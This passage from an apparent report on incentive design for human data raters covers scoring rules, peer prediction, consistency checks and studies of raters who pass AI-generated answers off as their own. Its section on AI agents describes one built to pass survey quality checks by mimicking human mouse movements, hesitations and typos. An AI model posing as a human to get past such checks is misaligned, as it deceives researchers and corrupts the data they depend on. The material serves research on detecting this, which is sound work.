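A requester can also ask a rater for a probability, such as an 80% chance that experts would prefer answer A. The requester then needs a scoring rule, a formula that sets the rater's pay based on the probability she gave and the answer that turned out to be right. A scoring rule is called proper if she can expect to earn the most by stating what she believes.

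The quadratic rule is the best-known example. If a rater reports a probability q that A is right, she earns 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if A is right and 1 − q² dollars if it is wrong. The table shows what a rater who is 80% sure of A can expect to earn.

| Probability she reports | Pay if A is right | Pay if B is right | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |
| 80% | 96 cents | 36 cents | 84 cents |
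| 100% | $1 | nothing | 80 cents |

A rater who believes p and reports q loses (p − q)² dollars on average, so small exaggerations cost her almost nothing. If she is 80% sure but reports 90%, she loses an average of one cent.

The quadratic rule also gives raters a fairly weak incentive to read the item. A rater who hasn't looked at it can report 50% and collect 75 cents. If reading would make her 95% sure, she can expect about 95 cents, a gain of 20 cents. A plain payment of $1 for picking the right answer would give her an average of 50 cents for guessing and 95 cents for reading, a gain of 45 cents. If reading takes an extra 60 cents' worth of her time, the top payment has to be about $3 under the quadratic rule and $1.33 under the plain one to make up for it. When only one item in ten is gold, both figures are ten times as high.

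The plain payment belongs to a family called V-shaped rules, named after the graph of expected pay against belief. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that such rules come close to the best possible when the rater is only deciding whether to make an effort. It also cites research in which the quadratic rule has the best worst case across a wide range of situations. A requester that needs to know how confident its raters are may find the quadratic rule worth its price, while one that mainly wants them to read can pay for right answers.

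Shah and Zhou preferred broad confidence levels to exact probabilities because psychologists have found that people are more comfortable with coarse categories. If a rater can't tell 70% confidence from 80%, paying her to report the difference yields little information.

### Risk and fines

If raters cared only about their average pay and the requester were free to fine them, it could reach Liu and colleagues' ideal with proportional pay and a single checked item. Suppose a batch contains 100 comparisons, and the rater's time costs her $80 if she works carefully and $20 if she guesses. Careful raters get every gold question right and guessers get half right. The requester could check one gold question, pay her $80 if she gets it right and fine her $40 if she gets it wrong. She would average $80 for careful work and $20 for guessing, so she would just cover her costs either way. Adding a few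 cents to the payment for a right answer would make careful work more profitable than guessing.

Few people would accept a job on those terms, and Shah and Zhou note that crowdsourcing platforms don't let requesters impose penalties. The table compares this rule with three that need no fines, using ten gold questions for each.

| Payment rule | Careful rater earns | Guesser earns on average |
|---|---|---|
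| One question: $80 if right, $40 fine if wrong | $80 | $20 |
| $12 per right answer | $120 | $60 |
| $12.30 per right answer, minus $40, never below zero | $83 | $23 |
| $80 for ten out of ten | $80 | 8 cents |

Without fines, simple proportional pay costs the requester 50% more, because it also rewards lucky guesses. The third rule avoids most of this extra cost by paying nothing for the first few right answers. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) analyses rules of this kind, which add up the scores from separate tasks, subtract a fixed amount and keep the total between zero and a cap.

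The ten-out-of-ten bonus looks cheapest only because the example assumes that careful raters never make mistakes. If they got 95% of answers right, they would pass 60% of the time, and the bonus would have to be about $134 to cover their costs on average. The third rule would need only new numbers. Paying $13.90 per right answer minus $50 would give them about $82 on average and still make care worthwhile. That seems better for both sides, and no rater would lose the whole payment over one mistake.

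Risk aversion also distorts double or nothing. Suppose a rater's satisfaction grows with the square root of her bonus, so that four times the money is worth twice as much to her. Doubling the bonus then makes it only 1.41 times as valuable to her, so she will skip any question on which she is less than 71% sure. Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this. For her, the bonus would have to start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with each right answer to restore the 50% cutoff. But the requester would have to know how she values money, and another rater may value it differently.

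Shah and Zhou argue that risk hardly matters on Mechanical Turk because people do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their luck soon averages out. The argument is much weaker for a lawyer who spends an afternoon on one task and could lose several hundred dollars.

### When the score leaves something out

Every rule so far treats careful work as a single quantity. Much rating work has several parts, and the requester can often score only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, argued that pay affects both how hard people work and how they divide their effort between tasks. If an employer pays for the parts it can measure, workers may spend less time on the rest.

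A rater might grade a long answer against a rubric of ten boxes and then write a comment explaining the answer's worst fault. The requester has gold answers for the boxes but no way to score the comment. On a flat fee, she spends 15 minutes on the boxes and 10 on the comment, because she takes some pride in it. The requester then offers 50 cents for every box she gets right. Spending five more minutes on the boxes would correct one more on average and earn her 50 cents, while spending them on the comment would earn her nothing. She shortens the comment to a line. Her recorded grading improves, although the comment may have been more useful to whoever has to fix the model.

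A larger bonus would make this worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the argument to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to money. It applies to raters only if they would put some effort into the comment without a bonus. If a rater would write one line regardless of pay, a bonus for the boxes can't draw effort away from the comment, so the requester might as well offer it.

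For a bonus on the boxes to harm the comment, the two parts must also compete for the rater's attention. If she has to read the answer closely to fill in the boxes, she may notice the fault she needs for the comment, and the bonus could improve both. The workers who used Checco and colleagues' plug-in didn't neglect the unmarked items, which is mildly reassuring, but every item in that job required the same kind of judgement.

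A requester could pay a reviewer to score some of the comments. If the reviewer reads one in ten, the bonus for a good comment must be ten times as large to have the same average effect, so the rater's pay depends more on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured work to one person and the rest to another. One rater would fill in the boxes for a bonus and another would write comments for a flat fee, but the requester would be paying two people to read the same answer.

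## Checking raters against each other and against themselves

Gold questions work only where somebody knows the right answer, so they can't be used for close calls. Without an answer key, a requester can still compare a rater's answers with other people's answers to the same items, or with the rater's own earlier answers. Ordinary raters then supply the answers that an expert would otherwise have to write.

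### Paying raters to agree

The simplest method is to have two raters judge the same item separately and pay both a bonus if their answers match. Researchers call this output agreement. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 in the ESP Game, where two strangers scored points by typing the same word for a picture.

A bonus for matching another rater can reward care, because two people who look carefully at the same thing will often say the same thing. But the bonus depends on predicting the other person's answer, and a rater's honest opinion isn't always the best prediction. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) illustrates this with product reviews. In its example, half of the products are good, and buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who dislikes her purchase will conclude that the product is probably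 bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it. If the site pays her to match that buyer, she is more likely to be paid if she says she liked it too. A rater is in the same position when she notices a mistake in a chatbot's answer that most people would miss.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other also rewards them for answering without looking at the items. Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, "yes" is right half the time, and each rater is right 80% of the time when she takes care. If both take care, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. If both say yes to everything, they agree on every item.

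Boi Faltings and colleagues proposed dividing the bonus by how common the answer is in the whole batch. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes their method, the peer truth serum, as a generalisation of output agreement. If 95% of the labels in a safety batch are "harmless", two raters who agree on "harmless" might earn $1.05 each, while two who agree on "harmful" might earn $20 each. A rater who hasn't read the item gains nothing by choosing one label over the other, because the rare label pays 19 times as much but is only a nineteenth as likely to match. A rater who has read it and found it harmful can expect to earn more by saying so if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the next rater will agree.

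### Scoring a forecast instead of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a different remedy, which they called the peer-prediction method. The name now covers any method that scores a rater by how her answers relate statistically to other people's, without using a known correct answer.

In their version, the rater gives only her own opinion. The requester works out what that opinion implies about the next rater's answer and pays her according to how good the forecast turns out to be, using a proper scoring rule. In the product example, "liked it" becomes a forecast that the next buyer has a 71% chance of liking the product, and "disliked it" becomes a forecast of 54%. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next buyer then said. A buyer who disliked the product can expect these average scores:

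- if she says so: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- if she says she liked it: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

An honest answer now scores better, even though she still expects to be in the minority. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic herself, but she has to trust the requester to do it correctly and expect the next buyer to be honest.

Miller and colleagues note that a requester can encourage effort by paying more per point. In their example, a buyer who tries the product and reports honestly averages −0.632 points, and one who says she liked it without trying it averages −0.656. If trying it takes 60 cents' worth of her time, each point has to be worth about $25 to make the effort worthwhile. Her pay for saying "liked it" would then vary by about $22 depending on what one other buyer said. If the requester added a fixed sum so that no buyer ever owed money, she would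 average about $15. The cost is so high because buyers' opinions in this example are only weakly related to quality. It would be lower on items where careful people usually agree.

The method has two other weaknesses. The requester must know in advance how raters' opinions are related, including figures like the 85% and 45% in the example. Honesty is also only one of several equilibria, situations where nobody can gain by changing her own behaviour alone. If every buyer says "liked it" without trying anything, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is much better than the −0.63 they would average through honest work. A buyer who answered differently would score lower.

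### Asking raters what other people will say

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that the requester can use without knowing anything about the answers in advance. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She scores well if her answer is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the question is whether a chatbot's reply is condescending. On average, raters predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" then scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and "no" scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method works because people treat their own reactions as evidence about everyone else's. A rater who finds the reply condescending expects more "yes" answers than other raters do, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicted. She can hold a minority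 opinion and still expect to earn the most by reporting it, which makes the method attractive for questions of taste.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that Prelec's guarantee holds only as the number of raters per item grows without limit, while a requester pays for every extra rating. They note that a later variant works with small groups but pays the maximum when everybody blindly gives the same answer. Making raters predict percentages on every item is also awkward, and people predict them poorly.

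### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own method needs only the raters' answers, provided that each rater judges several items. Two raters who say yes to everything will agree on an item they share, but they will also "agree" on two unrelated items. Careful raters agree more often on the same item than on different ones. The score for a shared item is therefore

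(1 if the two raters' answers to it match, otherwise 0) − (1 if one rater's answer to a second item matches the other rater's answer to a third, otherwise 0)

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two raters both say yes to item B. The first rater also says no to item A, and the second says no to item C and yes to item D. They get 1 point for agreeing on B. The requester then compares the first rater's answer on A with the second rater's answer on either C or D, chosen at random, and subtracts a point if the answers match. They match only when C is chosen, so the raters average 0.5 points. If both had said yes to everything, they would always lose the point and get nothing.

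For the raters who are each right 80% of the time, the averages come out like this:

| The two raters | Agree on the same item | Agree on different items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One careful, one flipping a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both flipping coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always saying yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The requester chooses which items to compare after the raters answer, so they can't treat those items differently. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no other equilibrium pays raters more than the one where everyone works hard and reports honestly. Raters could all swap yes and no and earn the same score, but they would still have to do the work first.

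A score of 0.18 is a rather weak incentive. If careful reading takes an extra 60 cents' worth of a rater's time and her partner is careful, each point must be worth at least $3.33 to make up for it. If her partner takes care on only half of his items, her average score falls to 0.09 and each point must be worth at least $6.67, so carelessness among some raters weakens the incentive for the rest.

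Peer prediction also works less well when most items in a batch have the same correct answer. If 95% of items are harmless and careful raters are right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of shared items and 76% of unrelated ones, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is 0.06. On items that split careful raters 60:40, the score is only 0.02. Peer prediction needs no answer key, but it still pays raters very little for careful work on items where careful people disagree.

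Luck will also typically move a careful rater's average over 100 shared items about 0.07 above or below 0.18. Shnayder and colleagues suggest averaging over all the available pairs of different items instead of drawing one pair at random, which would reduce the typical gap to about 0.05.

### Scales and overlapping labels

When there are more than two possible grades, raters can earn more by merging some of them. Suppose they grade answers from 1 to 5. A rater who would give a 1 knows that the other rater may well give a 2. If both agree to report 1 whenever they think 1 or 2, they will match more often on shared items, and the subtraction won't fully cancel the gain. The requester then can't tell which answers the raters thought were a 1 and which a 2.

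Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is in 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave each other's work, covering 104 grading questions. Exact agreement is safe when seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely than usual. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three options and for none with four or five.

Their solution, called correlated agreement, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers i and j, the requester calculates

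Δ(i, j) = P(one rater says i and the other says j on the same item) − P(i) × P(j)

and counts the pair as a match if Δ is above zero. A 2 and a 3 then match if they occur together more often than chance would produce, so raters have no reason to shade their grades towards each other. The requester can estimate Δ from the raters' own answers, using one half of the items to set the matches for the other half.

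Shnayder and colleagues proved that no joint strategy pays more than honest work under this rule, and that any strategy that ignores the items earns zero on average. The guarantee is slightly weaker than Dasgupta and Ghosh's, because some dishonest strategies can pay as much as honest work. If two labels such as "ape" and "monkey" correlate positively with exactly the same set of answers, the rule scores them identically, so a rater who has done the work loses nothing by using them interchangeably. About half of the grading questions had no such labels.

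### Shortcuts that every rater can see

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a rater who makes no effort knows nothing about the item. Real raters can see at a glance which answer is longer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, built a general objection on this point, with students who grade each other's essays as their main example. It runs as follows:

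1. A rater can report more than one thing about an item. Careful judgement takes effort, but she can see length, formatting or spelling mistakes almost for free.
2. Other raters see the same surface features, so reports based on them will match, possibly better than careful judgements do.
3. The requester sees only the reports. Unless it already knows what pattern careful judgements would make, it can't tell which of the two it has received.
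4. A payment rule based only on reports must therefore pay the same for any two sets of reports with the same pattern.

Therefore, no such rule can guarantee that careful work pays best. If careful work takes effort, there will always be situations in which every rater would be better off reporting the surface feature. Researchers call this kind of answer a cheap signal.

The raters in the table show how large the problem can be. Suppose they both pick the longer of two answers, and the longer one is A half the time. They will agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so they will average 0.5. Careful raters, who have to read the answers, average 0.18.

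### Would occasional checks do better alone?

Gao and colleagues then consider a requester who can have an expert check some of the items, and who either uses peer prediction for the rest or pays a fixed sum for them. Peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, even though it uses more information. They prove that, for every peer prediction method they knew of, making careful work the best-paid equilibrium takes at least as many checks with peer prediction as with the fixed sum.

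Suppose an expert always knows the right answer, and a match with the expert on a checked item pays $10. Careful raters match 80% of the time. Raters who pick the longer answer match 50% of the time, because in this batch length has nothing to do with quality. Care is then worth $3 on a checked item and costs 60 cents on every item. If unchecked items pay a fixed sum, the requester has to check 20% of the work. If they pay $2 per point of Dasgupta and Ghosh's score instead, the number depends on what the other raters do:

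| Pay for unchecked items | What the requester assumes about the other raters | Share it must check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Nothing | 20% |
| Peer score | They are already careful | 9% |
| Peer score | They will settle on whichever habit pays the group better | 34% |
| Peer score | They all pick the longer answer, and one rater must gain by stopping | 40% |

Peer scores cut the checking needed by more than half if raters expect each other to be careful. If raters have settled on a shortcut, the peer scores reward them for it, and the checks have to outweigh both that reward and the effort of careful work. If a fixed sum replaces the peer scores, a rater doesn't need to consider what the others will do. The group that made the objection had already used checks with fixed credit to grade coursework in a large class over three years, and reported that it worked well.

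Gao and colleagues assume that the requester doesn't care how much it pays out, which suits grades and points but not wages. They also assume that it chooses which items to check without looking at the raters' answers. They suggest it might do better to check more when the answers look suspicious, for example when response length predicts a group's choices almost perfectly.

### Replies to the objection

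Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, had called checks very wasteful at the scale required. They also proved that if there is any chance that some raters are honest and competent regardless of pay, full effort is essentially the only equilibrium. But that proof again assumes that a rater who makes no effort knows nothing about the item. If 99% of raters pick the longer answer and 1% are reliably careful, a rater who follows the majority still averages about 0.5 per item, while one who reads carefully averages almost nothing.

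Shnayder and colleagues answered the objection by pointing out that raters gain from a shortcut only if its score, together with the effort it saves, beats the score for honest work. Some shortcuts score badly. Raters who share only a vague first impression will match less often than raters who all look for a definite feature, and a definite feature may be too rare to score well. If raters choose A only when it contains a table, and this happens in one item in ten, they average 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, the same as the careful raters. This reply doesn't help with length, because judging by length can average 0.5, the highest possible on a question with two options.

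A requester that suspects a particular shortcut can correct for it. If the suspected shortcut is picking the longer answer, the requester could compare raters' choices only between items on which the longer answer is on the same side. Raters who just pick the longer answer would then agree on the unrelated items too, and their score would fall to zero. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of correction for answers copied from an AI. The correction covers only shortcuts the requester has thought of.

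### What workers did in experiments

Since careful work and shared shortcuts can both be stable, only experiments can show which one people settle on. In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction method, described in *Trick or Treat*. Participants played together in real time over many rounds and learned to coordinate on answers that gave the requester no useful information. In another 2014 experiment, Faltings and colleagues found no such problem with the peer truth serum.

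Shnayder and colleagues note that Faltings's participants had many possible answers, which makes it harder for strangers to choose the same uninformative one. A comparison between two chatbot answers has only two options, and length is an obvious shortcut. However, raters who work alone and never learn what their partners said have less chance to coordinate than people in a repeated game, though contract raters who share a group chat have more.

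Workers responded to the Bayesian truth serum in the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, and so did people in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, which used questionnaires asking whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms. A third of the items didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and people paid according to their scores answered more truthfully. This is good evidence about honesty but weaker evidence about effort, because knowing whether a name is familiar takes no work.

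Most people can't follow the formulas, so *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu, 2016) tested whether a plain description would be enough. On Mechanical Turk, 1,135 workers each labelled the main emotion in ten tweets, choosing from 20 emotions, "no emotion" and "other". They earned 50 cents and could get a 10-cent bonus, which the researchers described in one of six ways. Some workers read that their answers had to show extra effort, satisfy experts or professors, or agree with other workers' answers. Others read one of two descriptions of the peer truth serum. In one, answers had to be "more surprisingly common" than predicted. In the other, they had to agree with other workers' answers and be "at the same time novel".

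Half of the workers got tweets with obvious emotions, and the wording made no significant difference for them. The others got tweets with sarcasm, negation or confusing phrasing. Among these workers, those who had read the "novel" description agreed with their peers more than any other group, though their lead over the "surprisingly common" group was barely significant (p = 0.045). The result fits earlier evidence that incentives work only where trying harder can improve the answer.

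The experiment is weaker evidence that the labels became more accurate. The researchers counted a label as correct if it was popular among the workers, so their measure of accuracy was a kind of agreement. Even on that measure, the "novel" group significantly beat only the group that read about extra effort (p = 0.023). Every group was offered the same 10-cent bonus, so the experiment tested the effect of a sentence and can't show whether the payment formula behind it works.

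Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding truthful answers and found limited and generally weak evidence that they change people's behaviour. Most of the methods are so complicated that researchers struggle to explain them to participants, which also makes them hard to test. A rater who doesn't understand her bonus can still respond to it if she trusts the requester's assurance that honest work pays best, but that assurance may be false if raters can all take the same shortcut.

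### Giving a rater the same item twice

Any comparison with other people puts a rater with unusual tastes at a disadvantage, but a comparison with her own earlier answers doesn't. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose that the requester pick some of a rater's items at random, slip them back into her queue and count how often she gives the same answer. They call this self-consistency monitoring, and survey designers have long used similar checks.

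In their coin-flip model, where η is the share of items on which a rater takes care, a guesser repeats her answer half the time. Careful raters also change their minds now and then, and δ (delta) measures how often: on a share δ of the items she judges carefully, her second answer is no better than a coin flip. Overall,

P(same answer both times) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats her answer 95% of the time. A rater who is careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time, and one who always guesses does so 50% of the time. The formula assumes that a rater is careful with an item on both occasions or on neither. If she decides afresh each time, η² replaces η in the formula, and the rater who is careful 80% of the time repeats her answer only 79% of the time, which makes her easier to catch.

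Repeating items has a large advantage over expert checks on close calls. The standard used earlier passes at least 80% of fully careful raters and at most 5% of those who take care on 80% of items. Meeting it takes about 75 repeated items. Checking against an expert's labels takes about 120 items if careful people split 95:5 on them, and more than 2,000 if they split 75:25. For a rater who does 1,000 items a week, 75 repeats add 7.5% to the cost of her work and require no expert.

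Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison using the estimated splits of opinion in real preference datasets. Self-consistency checks made fewer errors than even the best possible expert check across a wide range of sample sizes, and the gap was widest on PKU, where most items were close calls. They calculated these results using assumed values of δ, so the results don't show how consistent real raters are.

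The value of δ matters because the requester sees only the repeat rate. A rater who repeats her answers 86% of the time might be careful on 80% of items with a δ of 0.1, or careful on all of them with a δ of 0.28. Close calls probably raise δ, since someone who barely prefers one answer today may prefer the other next week. The rater who gave the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 may have had no settled opinion. A requester could estimate δ by giving repeated items to a few people it trusts to be careful, though their δ may differ from other raters'. The requester also has to leave enough time between the two showings, or a rater may remember what she clicked.

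A more serious gap is that careless raters in the model all choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice 100% of the time without reading anything, compared with 95% for a careful rater. A bonus for consistency would pay her more for following that rule than for rating carefully. The same is true of a rater who always picks the answer with more headings or a more confident tone.

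The requester can catch a rater who always clicks on the left by swapping the two answers' positions on the second showing, since she will then contradict herself every time. Swapping won't catch a rater who chooses by length, but her perfect consistency might, since a careful rater with a δ of 0.1 has only about a 2% chance of choosing the same answer both times on all 75 items. Checking for perfect consistency would also flag honest people with firm tastes, and a rater who knew about the check could evade it by giving a few random answers.

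The requester could instead change the item in a way that shouldn't matter. Suppose a rater chose the longer of two answers. Before showing her the pair again, the requester pads the answer she rejected with empty sentences until it is the longer one. She should choose the same answer again if she read both, but she will switch if she just picked the longer one. The requester has to guess which shortcut a rater is using before it can design the test, and padding wouldn't catch a rater who copies the choices of an AI model that ignores length.

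## Raters who have an AI do the rating

A rater can paste two answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and click on that one. This shortcut gets past most of the checks described so far. If the chatbot gets 95% of gold questions right, a rater who copies it will pass as often as a careful rater. If two raters copy the same chatbot, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can pay them as much as two raters who both pick the longer answer, and more than a careful pair. Raters who go by length fail gold questions on which the shorter answer is better, but copying a chatbot takes little effort and often gives the right answer.

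Researchers have measured how often crowdworkers and survey respondents use AI to do their tasks, mostly by studying written answers, because copied text leaves traces. The evidence about contract raters who train commercial models comes from leaked documents and from workers who talked to journalists.

### The first measurements

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to shorten a medical abstract to about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers chose this job because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. They also had 128 summaries of the same abstracts, written by people for a 2019 study.

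Ready-made detectors did poorly. In the researchers' test, GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on the old human summaries, the original abstracts and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It was right about 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen in training.

In the new experiment, 44 workers produced 46 different summaries. The classifier gave 21 of them (46%) a probability above 50% of coming from an AI, and 15 (33%) a probability of at least 98%. The often-quoted estimate that 33–46% of crowdworkers used AI comes from these results. With so few summaries, the margin of error is wide, and the lower figure could be anywhere from 20% to 45%.

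The researchers had also logged keystrokes, which the classifier didn't use. Workers had typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five human at the stricter threshold. This is weak evidence that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI, since a classifier that wrongly flagged one human summary in five would still label all five human about a third of the time. The 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the original abstract are better evidence. The classifier attributed ten of them to AI, which fits the idea that workers had pasted in a chatbot's answer.

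A few weeks later the group repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* that three ways of counting gave estimates of AI use between 33% and 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries in which workers had pasted text and 9% of the others. Nobody had told these workers to avoid AI, so using it broke no rule. The figures are a baseline for 2023, on a task unusually well suited to chatbots.

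### Requests and obstacles

The second Prolific study tested whether a requester could discourage AI use. The researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the summary task. Some workers got no request, some got a hint to use their own words, and some were asked directly not to use AI. Within each group, workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, as text with copying and pasting disabled, or as an image that they couldn't copy from.

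With no request and no obstacle, the estimated share of AI use was 27.6%. Combining a direct request with the image reduced this to 15.9%. The hint made almost no difference. Workers who knew that researchers were tracking AI use on such platforms were no less likely to use AI.

Obstacles seem to work by making AI slower to use. Workers who admitted using AI finished 22% sooner than the others on average, but the time saving was no longer statistically clear when there was an obstacle. The image would be a weaker obstacle today, since current chatbots can read screenshots.

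Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI gives a poor count of those who did. The researchers caught 31 workers using strict rules based on signs such as how a worker pasted text and how long she took, but only 11 of them admitted using AI. Another 31 admitted it among the 689 workers whom the researchers' methods had not caught. The direct request also had a drawback, because workers who read it kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's important keywords. The researchers suspect that these workers became reluctant to reuse the abstract's phrases, even though doing so is a legitimate way to summarise.

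### Measurements from 2025

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected a participant of using AI if she admitted it, if she copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or if she pasted as many times as there were written questions. These rules flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval ratings above 98%, so the usual reputation filter had not kept AI users out.

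All 150 people who took a version of the survey on Prolific denied using AI, including the five whom the pasting rules flagged. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants in the basic survey had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or running several accounts.

Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI. The number of suspected AI users fell from four to zero, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled pasting, but at least 27.5% of workers still seemed to use AI, and 14% sent back no keystroke data, probably because they had switched off the tracking script. Many of the rest still didn't work carefully, and about 29% of the answers were junk, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. The simple model of a rater's choice predicts this, because blocking one shortcut doesn't give raters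 more reason to choose careful work over the next shortcut.

Other estimates from this period are rougher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) puts the share of suspicious answers in one laboratory's studies at up to 45%. Xu and Malkin call this an upper bound because it counts people who copied or pasted text for any reason. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. Researchers who had encountered the problem were probably more likely to reply, while others may have had AI answers in their data without noticing.

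### AI agents that work alone

In these studies, a person copied text between the survey and a chatbot. An AI agent can operate the browser itself, reading each page, ticking boxes and typing answers. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one in 2025 that passed nearly all the usual quality checks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the agent also imitated human mouse movements, hesitations and typing mistakes.

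Researchers disagree about how many people use such agents. Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents on ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their detector flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor, while real AI agents did better than people on nearly every measure of quality, so they conclude that old-fashioned scripts probably produced most of the flagged answers.

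Gordon works for Prolific, which paid for the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed in a trial and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that other researchers can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it to them. A trial of this size also couldn't rule out a false alarm rate of about 2%, so the few flagged respondents outside Mechanical Turk may all have been human.

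*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used other tests and got higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Prolific was at the low end and Mechanical Turk near the top. Not every failure is an agent, since people hurrying at home may fail more often than people sitting in front of a researcher. In an earlier investigation, which the Association for Psychological Science also describes, researchers interviewed respondents whose answers looked like a bot's and found that they were people, many of them in India with limited English.

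Commercial agents also sometimes refuse. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin asked three of them to complete the drone survey. Google's Gemini agent refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude agent often completed the basic survey, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked people not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version seven times out of 30. When the agents did finish, they nearly always said they were AI if the survey asked. Agents may refuse less often when a rater asks them to choose the better of two answers, because that is less obviously a request for a human opinion.

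Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey from a link is much easier than staying on a platform that checks identities and tracks accounts over time. Rothschild once advised Prolific, and Gordon is a co-author. Their argument is reasonable for fake respondents but less reassuring for an AI developer, because a contract rater is a real person who can pass an identity check and then hand her work to an agent. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company also monitors behaviour during a study. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, points out that nobody has independently tested such defences against people trying to beat them.

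### Contract raters

In 2025, Inc. magazine reported large-scale cheating on a project that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran for Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises the findings, which came from internal documents and former contractors. The project was supposed to employ experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

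Former contractors said that nobody checked qualifications and that many spammers got paid because there were too few reviewers to catch them. Some who lost their accounts disguised their location and came back. One former manager said Scale once added 800 spammers to a single team. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents support the claim that Scale had a problem, but they don't show how much AI-written work Google received.

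*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes dismissals among contractors who review and improve OpenAI's models. Cox published it in September 2026, a week after reporting on Project Lily, having obtained further internal documents and spoken to three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, those projects can include more than 10,000 people.

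Under the rules in the documents, contractors who review other contractors' work must look out for AI use, but may not use AI themselves, even to correct grammar or translate. They may not use AI detectors either, on the grounds that these are unreliable. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. They must never tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since the contractor could then hide it better.

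Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that many people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This person had wanted "a little boost" and said the job brought no joy.

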